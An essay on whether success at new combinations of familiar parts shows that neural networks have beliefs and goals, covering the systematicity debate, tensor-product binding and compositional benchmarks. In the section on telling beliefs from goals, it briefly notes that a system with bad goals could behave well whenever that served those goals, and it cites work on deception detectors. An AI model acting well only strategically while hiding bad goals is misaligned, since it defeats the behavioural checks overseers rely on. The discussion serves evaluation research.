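# Does compositional generalization show that a model has beliefs and goals?

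## The question and the argument behind it

Compositional generalization is success on new combinations of familiar parts. A child who has learned to fetch the red cup and the blue plate can usually fetch the blue cup at the first request. Some artificial neural networks, which are computer systems that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, can do something similar with words, pictures or errands. People explain the child's success by saying that she knew where the cups were and wanted the blue one, and they may be inclined to explain a machine's success in the same way, by its beliefs and goals. Philosophers of mind have long asked questions like whether such success is good evidence of beliefs and goals, and the answer now matters in practice to people who have to decide how far to trust an AI system.

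### Beliefs and goals explain action together

Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because each is directed at a proposition, a claim that can be true or false, such as that it is raining. Neither explains an action alone. For example, someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, follows a long tradition in treating a belief as a representation of how the world is, and a desire as a representation of how it should become or a ranking of ways it might be. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, discusses an account that identifies desire only by how it works with belief to produce action, regardless of how it feels.

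The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) shows why the definition of desire has to include belief. On the simplest action-based theory, a creature desires something if it is disposed to act in ways that bring that thing about. By this standard, a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. The usual fix is to define desire as a disposition to do whatever the creature *believes* is likely to bring the thing about. Janet, who wants a yellow mango, will go to the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. Her actions change with her beliefs while her goal stays the same, and stuttering does not follow this pattern.

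A belief is a state that represents how things are and, together with the system's goals, guides its actions. A goal is a state that determines what the system aims for and, given its beliefs, which actions it takes. "Goal" means much the same as "desire" but has fewer connotations. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that people already talk about the "models" and "goals" of AI systems, and that these words commit the speaker to less about whether the systems have minds.

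Whether AI models have beliefs and goals matters for explaining and predicting what they do. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that if language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, we can explain their actions as we explain those of people and animals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe an "intentional triad" of belief, desire and action, in which knowing any two often lets an observer predict the third. An observer of animals starts with a decent guess about their drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting, mating) and can work back from action to belief. This is harder with a language model because both its beliefs and its goals are uncertain, and many pairings of the two fit the same behaviour.

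Distinguishing an AI system's beliefs from its goals matters a great deal for safety. As Chalmers observes, a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. A list of the concepts active inside the system would not show which was the case. Yet Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. They note that watching behaviour has a particular weakness, because a system with bad goals could behave well whenever doing so served those goals.

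### Language models, prompts and policies

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives "To be or not to" and may assign the highest probability to "be". The model produces longer text by adding its prediction to the input and predicting again. Developers turn the model into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. The text that a user or developer gives the model is called the prompt. A new prompt changes the task but not the network's learned settings.

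Robotics and game-playing research has a related idea called a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes a situation and a stated goal and returns an action. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), which credits the idea to Kaelbling (1993), writes it as π(a | o, g), the probability of action a given observation o and goal g. Often g is a state of the environment that the agent is rewarded for reaching. It can also be a picture of the desired result or an instruction in words, as in the robot-manipulation paper *MuST* (2025). A language model that carries out a prompted task fits the same description, with the instruction as g.

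However, the letter g names a slot in the input, and calling that slot "goal" does not show that anything inside the system functions as a goal.

### How to test for new combinations

Language models learn from so much uncontrolled text that success on an unusual sentence is hard to interpret. The model may have recombined familiar words, or its training data may have included a very similar sentence. Millière and Buckner describe the standard remedy, which is to build an artificial dataset and restrict which examples are used for training. For example, a word might appear only as a subject in the training sentences and only as an object in the test sentences.

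*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) states the requirements formally. Let P be the set of parts, R the set of rules for combining them and C the set of combinations. The test must satisfy

C_train ∩ C_test = ∅, P_test ⊆ P_train, and R_test ⊆ R_train.

The test uses only parts and rules that occurred in training, but in new combinations. For instance, a model learns that "jump twice after run" means RUN JUMP JUMP and that "run and turn left" means RUN LTURN. In the test, it is given "jump twice and turn left", and the right answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN.

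A test of compositional generalization requires every part to appear in training. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on grids of paired properties, such as four shapes by eight colours. In one setting they trained on only 11 of the 32 combinations, but included every shape and every colour at least once. Otherwise, a generator that failed to produce a green star might simply never have been trained on green. Accuracy also depends heavily on how much of the grid the training covers. When the properties were position and size, accuracy for size on unseen pairings was 46.3% after training on a quarter of the grid and 99.7% after training on three quarters. A claim that a model generalizes compositionally is therefore a claim about its result on one particular split between training and test combinations.

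People sometimes confuse compositional generalization with a weaker property, compositional behaviour. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) distinguishes the two. Compositional behaviour means roughly that a model that gets the parts right also gets the whole right. A model could show this even if it had been trained on every whole it was tested on.

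### The argument in four steps

The inference from new combinations to beliefs and goals runs like this:

1. The system acts appropriately on combinations that it never met in training.
2. The best explanation is that it has separate, reusable representations of the parts.
3. Some of these representations do the work of beliefs, and others do the work of goals.
4. Whatever does the work of a belief or a goal is a belief or a goal.

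If all four claims hold, the system has beliefs and goals. Experimenters can check only the claim about performance by observation alone. The step to reusable representations is an inference to the best explanation, similar to the one Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made about human thought in 1988, and its strength depends on which rival explanations have been ruled out. Whether the representations then work as beliefs and goals depends on what the rest of the system does with them. The last step is philosophical, since it is true almost by definition under some theories of belief, while others set further conditions.

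### A courier robot

A hypothetical robot delivers parcels in a building with six destination rooms and five corridors. Every trip begins in the depot, where six parcels sit on a rack. The robot receives a slip with the parcel and destination room written on it, and a sensor reading that identifies the one corridor blocked that day. These 17 parts (6 parcels, 6 rooms and 5 blocked corridors) can be combined into 6 × 6 × 5 = 180 cases. The engineers train the robot on 60 cases that together include all 17 parts, and they keep the other 120 for the test.

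Suppose the robot learned a lookup table with 60 rows, each pairing one whole case with a finished sequence of movements. The robot handles every training case perfectly, but the table has no row for taking parcel 2 to room 4 with corridor 3 blocked. If the robot uses the most similar row instead, it may take parcel 2 to room 5, take the wrong parcel to room 4, or drive up to the barrier in corridor 3 and stop.

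A table with all 180 rows would pass, of course. Millière and Buckner recall a thought experiment of this kind by the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that converses by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges. No conversation would expose it. For the courier, however, the engineers know what the training contained, and 60 examples do not fill 180 rows. (Language models are not such machines in a literal sense either, Millière and Buckner add, because they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only so much.)

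Now suppose the robot has reusable parts. It stores the location of each parcel, room and corridor on its map. For each trip, it picks up the parcel, removes the blocked corridor from the map, searches for the shortest remaining route to the room and drives there. Seventeen entries and one procedure cover all 180 cases. This robot also makes the third step of the argument look attractive. It records which corridor is blocked, which is a fact about the world, and which room the parcel should go to, which is an outcome to bring about. If a different corridor is blocked, the robot changes its route but keeps the same destination, which is how Janet behaved about the mango.

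But a third robot could pass the test by memorising routes. Every trip begins at the same rack, so the route depends only on the room and the blocked corridor, and there are just 30 such pairs. The 60 training cases could easily include every pair twice, with a different parcel each time. A robot that memorised 30 routes and six pick-up movements would then get all 120 test cases right. It does recombine, because it joins a familiar pick-up to a familiar route. But it has no record of corridor 3 that is separate from its record of room 4, so it can't have a belief about the corridor and a separate goal about the room.

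An imperfect score can overstate a system's ability even more. Suppose each room has one usual corridor, and the robot needs a detour only when that corridor is the blocked one. The blockage then matters in 36 of the 180 cases. A robot that ignored its sensor completely would be right in the other 144, or 80%.

The third robot has a counterpart in experiments by Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to apply chains of operations to strings of letters. Different chains often compute the same function. For example, sorting a string before finding its most frequent letter doesn't change the answer. Models trained only on final answers scored roughly 80% on new chains when each had an equivalent in training, and close to zero when none did. Models also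 trained on the intermediate results stayed near perfect on new chains of the same length, even with operations for which no two chains computed the same function. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a combination should count as new only if it requires a new mapping from inputs to outputs.

To follow this advice, the courier's engineers could train the robot on 20 of the 30 pairs of room and blocked corridor, with three parcels for each pair, which again makes 60 cases. The remaining ten pairs supply 60 of the 120 test cases, and the robot with memorised routes has no stored route for any of them. The engineers should also check that blockages force detours in a fair share of the cases in both sets. Otherwise, a robot that ignores the sensor could still do well.

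They cannot use training scores instead of the test, because all three robots scored perfectly in training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) makes the general point that compositional and non-compositional solutions can fit the same training data, and that something else, such as the network's design or earlier training, has to favour the compositional kind.

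Even passing the harder test would leave open whether the robot has beliefs and goals. Without the slip, the robot may just sit in the depot, which would suggest that reaching room 4 was an instruction it converted into movement and perhaps never its own goal. Its record of the blocked corridor may affect only its route planner. And someone could accept that the robot's states function as beliefs and goals do, but deny that this is enough to make them beliefs and goals.

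### Necessary, sufficient or evidence

People who connect recombination with goals may be making any of three claims. If recombination is *necessary* for having goals, a system that really cannot recombine has none, but passing a test of recombination doesn't show that a system has goals. If it is *sufficient*, a system that passes has goals, but one that fails may have them too. If it is *evidence*, a pass makes it more likely that the system has goals, by an amount that depends on what else could have produced the pass.

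Very simple devices are a problem for the claim that compositional generalization is sufficient for beliefs and goals. A thermostat responds correctly to any combination of room temperature and setting, including combinations that have never occurred in the house. Chalmers is willing to say that it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. He counts these as propositional attitudes in a generalized sense, but doubts that they are attitudes in the ordinary sense. If a model's beliefs and goals are supposed to be more than the kind a thermostat has, showing that it has them takes more evidence than correct responses to new combinations.

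List compares an indicator of agency to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but is not what the ability to drive consists in. List's indicator is whether we explain a system well by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires, but the comparison also applies to recombination. A licence is evidence that its holder can drive because few people who cannot drive have one, and it would be no evidence if the authorities sent one to every household. Recombination is likewise strong evidence of beliefs and goals only if few systems without them can do it.

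Probability theory makes this exact. A pass favours one hypothesis over a rival by the ratio

P(pass | hypothesis) / P(pass | rival).

If the courier has separate records of rooms and corridors, it is nearly certain to pass. The ratio is very large when the alternative is a robot with the 60-row table, because that robot would have to guess its way through 120 deliveries. When the alternative is a robot with 30 memorised routes, the ratio is about 1 on the original test, so a pass gives no reason to prefer either explanation. On the harder test it is again very large. A robot that has delivery as its own goal and one that only turns slips into movements would both pass either test, so the ratio between those two hypotheses stays at 1.

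## The systematicity argument and what it explains

The courier with separate records of rooms and corridors can make trips it never practised, and one might infer that any system that can do the same has similar records. In the best-known inference of this kind, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that human thoughts consist of reusable symbols, because otherwise it would be a coincidence that people's abilities to think come in related groups. They were attacking connectionism, the proposal that the mind is a network of simple linked units. Today's language models descend from the networks they discussed.

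### The argument of 1988

Native English speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. This would be surprising if they had learned English by memorising a phrase book, because they might then know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn claim that thoughts are linked in the same way as sentences, and they call this property systematicity. A "punctate" mind, which lacks systematicity, might be able to think only seventy-four unrelated thoughts. They hold that no such mind exists.

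Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. Structured symbols explain this by default, because both thoughts consist of the same symbols in different positions.
3. Connectionist networks do not explain it, unless they implement a system of structured symbols.
4. So the mind is a system of structured symbols, whatever the brain looks like at a lower level.

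Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two tiny machines that infer A from "A and B". One machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The expression "A&B" contains "A" as a part, and the rule applies to anything of that form, so the machine can also get C from "C&D". The other machine is a network in which a unit labelled "A&B" excites a unit labelled "A". Only the label has parts, and erasing it would not change how the network runs. The network would need two more units and a new connection to get C from "C&D". Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system classical if, like the tape machine, it has complex representations with meaningful parts and its operations depend on how those parts are arranged.

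A network of the second kind can have a unit for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". A connectionist could decide to build only networks that have both. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this merely stipulates the pattern, and that the connectionist must still say what mechanism makes every mind systematic. They accept that a network can run a classical system, much as transistors can run a word processor, but then the symbols explain the systematicity. *Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma. Connectionism is inadequate as a theory of the mind if it can't explain systematicity, and if it explains systematicity by implementing symbols, it isn't an alternative to the classical theory.

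### Productivity and inference

Productivity is the ability to produce or understand an unlimited number of sentences, or think an unlimited number of thoughts, by finite means. Fodor and Pylyshyn believe that people have this ability in principle, though nobody lives long enough to use it fully. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted this, pointing to how badly people cope with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blame limited memory, since people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. But they don't want their case to depend on this dispute, and systematicity gives them the same conclusion without any claim about infinity. The courier can be systematic about all its possible trips even though there are only 180 of them, too few for it to be productive.

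Inferential coherence concerns how a thinker uses its thoughts. People who infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store." A network with a separate unit for each sentence could draw the inference from two names and from four, but not from three. Inferential coherence is closer to belief than the mere ability to have a thought is. A record that corridor 3 is blocked is of little use to the courier unless it helps the courier choose a suitable route for every room.

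The parts must also keep their meaning from one combination to the next. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. Idioms are an exception, since someone who knows the words "kicked" and "bucket" can't work out from them that a man who kicked the bucket has died.

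### A list can hold four sentences without explaining them

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a group of minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. For example, a and b could name two people, and R could mean "sees". A mind that stored all four sentences in a plain list would behave perfectly systematically, and a list is probably the most efficient way to store so few.

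But the list does not explain why every mind in the group has all four sentences. A list that contains aRb can include or omit each of the other three, so there are eight such lists. Four of them leave out bRa, and only one is complete. If the minds instead build sentences from a, b and R by a single rule, any mind that can form aRb has everything it needs to form the other three.

Goodale and Mascarenhas distinguish systematicity from generalization. An observer can see generalization in behaviour, whereas the systematicity challenge is to explain why certain abilities always go together. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, agrees that the two sides never disputed whether a network could in principle behave systematically, and adds that excellent benchmark scores are not enough to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn.

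The distinction makes it harder to infer from one AI model's behaviour that it has reusable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain a pattern across all minds, which a single model can't show by handling all four sentences. It may simply have the list. Success on a held-out combination, such as bRa after training on the other three sentences, would be evidence against the list, as with the courier's 60-row table.

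Compositional generalization is therefore evidence that a model has reusable parts, and this inference needs no premise about what all minds have in common. It leaves open what the parts are like. Most connectionist replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn try to show that a network can have usable parts that are not classical symbols.

### Parts as patterns of activity

In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) objects that the 1988 argument, if it worked, would show that even networks that implement symbol systems cannot combine meanings systematically, which everyone agrees they can. The argument starts with networks in which a single unit stands for each concept. It then extends the conclusion to distributed representations, in which a pattern over many units stands for a concept, without making an exception for networks that implement symbol systems. Chalmers concludes that this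 extension is the mistake. A defender can restrict the argument to non-classical systems, but must then assume that only classical parts can produce systematicity, which is the point in dispute.

Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) shows how a distributed pattern can record who did what to whom. Each role (such as agent, the one who acts) and each filler (such as John) is a vector, a row of numbers giving the activity of a group of units. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. It then adds the bindings together.

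Let agent = (1, 0), patient = (0, 1), John = (1, 2) and Mary = (3, 1). In "John loves Mary", John is the agent and Mary is the patient:

```
John ⊗ agent     Mary ⊗ patient     John loves Mary
    1  0       +      0  3       =       1  3
    2  0              0  1               2  1
```

To find out who the agent is, multiply each row of the sum by the agent vector. The first row gives 1×1 + 3×0 = 1 and the second gives 2×1 + 1×0 = 2, so the answer is (1, 2), which is John. The patient vector gives (3, 1), which is Mary. The grid for "Mary loves John" has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the two sentences have different codes. If the network had simply added the vectors for John and Mary, it would have got (4, 3) for both. (The example leaves out the verb, which would need a third role and longer role vectors.)

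This recovery is exact because the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. *Tensor Product "Variable Binding" and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Penn's slides on Smolensky's paper, also lists a weaker condition, linear independence, which means that no vector is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose the patient vector were (1, 1). The grid for "John loves Mary" would have the rows (4, 3) and (3, 1), and multiplying by the agent vector would give (4, 3), a blend of John and Mary. Multiplying by (1, −1) instead cancels the patient and keeps the agent, which gives John's vector, (1, 2). If both roles had the same vector, no calculation could separate John from Mary.

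Tensor product codes also depend on one another, unlike the entries on a list. Adding the grids for "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary" gives the rows (4, 4) and (3, 3), the same result as adding the grids for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Smolensky notes the same dependence in a set of two-letter strings and treats it as a limitation, because a network that stored two sentences by adding their codes would store both pairs identically. But the dependence also means that the codes for any three of the sentences determine the code for the fourth, so a network that uses this scheme cannot have a code for "John loves Mary" that is completely independent of its code for "Mary loves John".

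Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts in such a scheme are not actually present. In the version where the patient is (1, 1), John's numbers appear in neither column of the grid, although one can calculate them. On the classical view, a symbol has effects because it is physically present in the expression, and they argued that a part that can only be calculated cannot have such effects.

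Some trained language models seem to use a related method. According to Millière and Buckner, researchers found models that mark an object and its properties with matching "binding ID" vectors, which the models add to their other activity. The researchers did not build this mechanism in. Millière and Buckner say it is still debated whether such mechanisms amount to a classical architecture.

### Chalmers's sentence networks

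Chalmers had already built networks in 1990 that bear on whether parts must be present to have effects. They processed sentences like "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John". With five choices each for the subject, verb and object, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. One network, the encoder, learned to compress each sentence into 13 numbers. A second learned to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence directly into the 13 for its passive version.

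After training on 75 pairs of sentences, the second network correctly converted all 50 remaining active sentences. A network trained in the opposite direction did equally well. Neither network extracted "John" from the code and moved it to another position. Chalmers points out that memorising the training pairs would not have helped with the 50 new ones. The result is a counterexample to the claim that an operation can respond to structure only if the parts are explicitly present.

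However, the test has a weakness, because the encoder had trained on all 250 sentences, including those in the test, so only the conversion was new. Chalmers had found that the encoder generalized poorly when it trained on a random sample of sentences. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes this to the codes he chose for the words, and reports 100% generalization with different codes. Chalmers also grants that his method is unrealistic as an account of learning, because people can form the passive without hearing more than half of all possible sentences. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether the networks offered in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, including this one, met the challenge.

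Building one successful network does not answer Fodor and McLaughlin's second objection. They wanted to know why minds *must* be systematic. They said that the same kind of architecture that supports both aRb and bRa could equally support aRb together with a representation of the last of the Mohicans.

Chalmers thinks this is the wrong comparison, because a human brain with slightly different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody concludes that human systematicity is an accident. He asks instead whether a system would still have become systematic if it had developed in somewhat different surroundings. Connectionists therefore need to identify a property that makes a network systematic, and then explain why normal development reliably produces it. Chalmers believed in 1993 that they had identified such a property but had not explained why development produces it.

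Training is the nearest thing an artificial network has to development. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) therefore say in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that one network with compositional abilities would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni announced such a method in 2023, though both Woydt and colleagues and Goodale and Mascarenhas dispute that it works. Reliability also matters for interpreting a test. A single success might be partly due to lucky initial settings, but if 20 networks start from different random settings and all handle the held-out combinations after the same training, there is a pattern to explain.

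### How systematic are minds?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned the premise that all thought is systematic. He argued that an animal may be able to think that a lion wants to eat it without being able to think that it wants to eat the lion. If so, systematic thought may be something humans develop, perhaps partly through language, and a general theory of mind need not imply that every mind has it.

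Fodor and Pylyshyn had already taken the opposite view, and expected animals to be systematic. If they weren't, they wrote, it would be common to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the reverse. They accept a few exceptions, such as an animal that responds to the whole shape of a predator, and expect each to have its own ecological explanation. But their example is about what an animal can perceive, whereas Dennett's is about what it can think that it wants. An animal could pass every test with squares and triangles and still lack the thought about eating the lion.

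People are not perfectly systematic in practice either. Millière and Buckner observe that the dispute over recent networks is partly about whether they should match an ideal symbol system or real human performance, which is sometimes unsystematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that an ability can be systematic even if people don't always show it. Someone who once had an unpleasant experience with a man called Bill may react differently to a sentence about Bill and still understand it. This defence is reasonable, but it also applies to machines. A model's occasional mistake on a new combination doesn't prove that it lacks reusable parts, so one has to check whether the mistakes follow a pattern, such as failing whenever a particular word appears in a new position.

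### Symbols do not guarantee systematicity

Another philosopher, Kenneth Aizawa, applied the demand for a guarantee to the classical side, arguing that a system can have structured symbols and still be unsystematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas give a simple example. Let a, b and c stand for Ann, Bill and Claire, and let I(a, b, c) mean that Ann introduced Bill to Claire. The usual rule allows any of the three symbols in any position. If the rule instead allows only a in the first position and only b or c in the other two, the system can represent that Ann introduced Bill to Claire, but not that Bill introduced Ann to Claire. Its symbols still have the kind of structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn require.

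Goodale and Mascarenhas defend the argument by saying that symbol systems are systematic *by default*. The restricted rule is more complicated than the ordinary one, so adding the restriction would need a reason. This seems right, but it weakens the second premise, because it makes systematicity the simplest outcome of structured symbols, not an inevitable one. Queloz thinks that classical systems, like networks, probably cannot meet the demand for a law of nature.

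Chalmers makes a similar point with a parody. Two imaginary behaviourists complain that models of the mind based on symbols *permit* conditioning (learning by association, as when a dog learns to expect food at the sound of a bell) but don't make it necessary. Since all of us can be conditioned, they conclude that the symbol theorists have failed. Anyone who rejects this argument must also reject the same argument against networks.

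What survives is a comparison of default outcomes, and for a trained network the default depends on training as well as architecture.

### From systematic behaviour to a mind

Fodor and Pylyshyn started with creatures that undoubtedly have thoughts and asked what those thoughts are made of. Inferring that an AI model has a mind because it behaves systematically reverses their argument. Even if every mind is systematic, the inference fails because things without minds could be systematic too.

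Fodor and Pylyshyn also did not think that flexible behaviour was what made something a mind. In a footnote, they discuss Smolensky's suggestion that a river fails to be a cognitive system only because it cannot satisfy many goals under many conditions. They reply that whether a river satisfies many goals depends on how one counts them, since one could say that it wants to reach the sea, and before that to get halfway there, then half of the remaining distance, and so on. The real difference, they say, is that states representing goals help cause what people do but not what a river does. The systematicity argument is about how representations are built, and it presupposes that they exist.

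The backward argument therefore needs the further premise that systems without beliefs and goals cannot behave systematically, or hardly ever do. This is false as a general claim, and two systems discussed in the debate are counterexamples. The tape machine has structured symbols of the classical kind and derives P from any expression of the form P&Q, including new ones, but it has no goals, and its symbols need not be about anything. Chalmers's network correctly converted 50 new sentences into the passive, but its code for "John" had no connection with any person, and nothing the network did depended on whether John loved Michael.

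A narrower premise could still be true of a particular test. Perhaps a system is unlikely to succeed at certain new combinations of circumstances and aims unless some of its reusable parts represent the circumstances, others represent the outcomes to bring about, and the two together select its actions. Anyone who infers beliefs and goals from a model's success on that test has to defend a premise of this kind.

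## What tests on new combinations have found in neural networks

Chalmers tested his 1990 network on only 50 new sentences. Since 2018, researchers have tested many more networks on shared benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems. Networks can now do very well when a new combination puts a word into a familiar kind of slot, but they do much worse when the structure itself is new.

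### The early benchmarks

*Generalization without systematicity* (Baroni and Lake, 2018) introduced SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates a command such as "walk twice" into the actions WALK WALK. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) counts 20,910 possible commands, built from 13 words, and describes several ways of dividing them between training and test. A random division makes the test easy, because even a small training set probably contains every short command in every position. In a harder division, "jump" occurs in training only as a command by itself, and the network must then carry out commands like "jump around right twice and walk thrice". Baroni and Lake tested recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. These handled commands close to the training examples, but Baroni and Lake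 write that the networks "fail spectacularly" when the task requires systematic recombination.

Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen followed in 2020 with COGS, in which a network translates English sentences into logical forms, formulas that record who did what to whom. They left 21 kinds of combination out of training and used them for the test. Eighteen are lexical, meaning that a word appears in a new role, such as a noun that was only a subject in training and is an object in the test. The other three are structural. For example, the training sentences include "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where "on the plate" describes the object, and the test includes "The cake on the table burned", where the same kind of phrase describes the subject.

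Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, measured how often a standard transformer still failed on the lexical kind of test. They compared it with the same type of network after a special form of training called meta-learning:

| Held-out combinations | Errors, standard training | Errors, meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" in longer commands | 99.27% | 0.22% |
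| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, 18 lexical kinds | 6.08% | 0.87% |

Meta-learning nearly solved these tests, but networks trained this way still got every item wrong on the three kinds of structural generalization in COGS and on SCAN commands that need a longer sequence of actions than any in training.

### Invented words and coloured discs

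In standard training each word has one fixed meaning, so a network can do well by storing facts about particular words. Lake and Baroni prevented this with a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. They generated 100,000 small invented languages, each with four words for colours and three for rules. For each language, they gave the network some worked examples and a new phrase in a single input, and trained it to produce the right row of coloured discs. The same words meant different things in the next language, so the network had to infer their meanings from the examples. Lake and Baroni then froze the network's settings and tested it on a language it had not been trained on.

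In one version of the test language, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. The word "fep" repeats the disc before it three times, "blicket" puts the disc before it on both sides of the disc after it, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it.

```
dax fep                     RED RED RED
wif blicket dax             GREEN RED GREEN
dax kiki lug                BLUE RED
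wif blicket dax kiki lug    BLUE GREEN RED GREEN
```

In the last line "kiki" applies to the whole phrase, so blue moves to the front and the green-red-green group follows it.

Lake and Baroni gave the same task to 25 people, who studied 14 examples and answered 10 new phrases with the examples still on the screen. Their answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time. Someone guessing at an answer they knew had two discs would be right 2.8% of the time. The network was right 82.4% of the time when Lake and Baroni sampled from its possible answers, and every time when they took its most probable answer. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

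Lake and Baroni deliberately trained this network to make typical human mistakes, such as giving every word exactly one disc, about as often as people did, so the closeness of 80.7% and 82.4% is less impressive than it looks. The perfect score is better evidence of recombination, although it comes from the most systematic of ten training runs, on ten phrases that all use the same three rules.

### The retests

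Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of the network that had been trained only on correct answers and generalized best. They kept the rules and examples of the original test, used Lake and Baroni's code to generate 100 new phrases, and tried each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network was right under every assignment for 51 phrases, under only some assignments for 24, and under none for the other 25.

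The network often failed on a phrase very close to one it could handle. In one example, "zup" means yellow and the examples show it only by itself. The network succeeded with "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", but it often failed when the first "zup" was changed to "wif", which should give three yellow discs followed by green, yellow, green. Across all the assignments, it answered this kind of phrase correctly in 1,993 of 4,320 runs, or 46%. Another 1,045 answers fit a different way of grouping the words, which the examples do not support, and the rest fit no grouping. Accuracy also depended on which colour the examples showed only by itself. It was 62% for green and 16% for yellow, although the colours are arbitrary labels.

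Lake suggested that Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffle the examples, in case the network had trouble with their original order. Accuracy on the phrase rose to 64% overall and to 41% for yellow. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that depending on the order of the examples is itself a failure of systematicity.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the rule for "fep" so that it repeated a disc a different number of times. All the rules in training had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn new rules within that range, though less accurately as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or once, which means leaving the disc as it is. It failed with these rules even when the examples included the phrase and its answer, so that it only had to copy them. When they trained a new network without any rules that produced four discs, it could not reliably repeat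 a disc four times, though it had trained on rules that produced three and five.

Lake and Baroni had conceded part of this in 2023, when they wrote that meta-learning alone would not let a standard network handle languages unlike those it had practised on. A language with a nine-times rule is unlike those languages. The 25 phrases that the network always got wrong are more damaging, because they used only rules from the original test. It is still unclear how people would do on these phrases, because Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test anyone, though they strongly doubt that people would make the same errors.

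Woydt and colleagues question how new the languages were in the first place. Lake and Baroni had set aside 200 languages to check the network's progress. If one ignores which word stands for which rule or colour, 179 of them used a combination of rules that also occurred in the training languages. A network could therefore have memorised many patterns of rules and needed only to fill in the names. Woydt and colleagues also found languages in which the network did badly, including one where it confused a "twice" rule with a "thrice" rule and was right only 41% of the time. (They appear to have used the version trained to make human mistakes, which may account for some of these errors.)

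### New words and new structures

Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, attribute much of the gap between lexical and structural scores to the tests, though the gap could also mean that networks are bad at recombining anything larger than a word. They compared an easy COGS task with a hard one, using a small transformer trained from scratch.

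In the easy task, the name Paula appears in training only in a kind of dictionary entry that pairs it with its logical form, while other names appear as subjects and objects. The network then interpreted sentences about Paula correctly 98% of the time. On the hard task, the one with "The cake on the table burned", it scored zero.

Jabbar and colleagues argue that the easy task takes just one inference, that Paula can go wherever other names go because its entry looks like theirs. When they tested this by giving Paula an entry shaped like a verb's, accuracy on sentences with Paula as the subject fell from 92% to 3% (on ReCOGS, a revised version of COGS). When they restored the entry but removed all names from subject position in training, accuracy was 22%. They also made the hard task easier by adding training sentences in which phrases with "beside" described the subject. The network could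 then interpret subjects described by phrases with "in" and "on" as well, and its accuracy rose from 4% to 87%.

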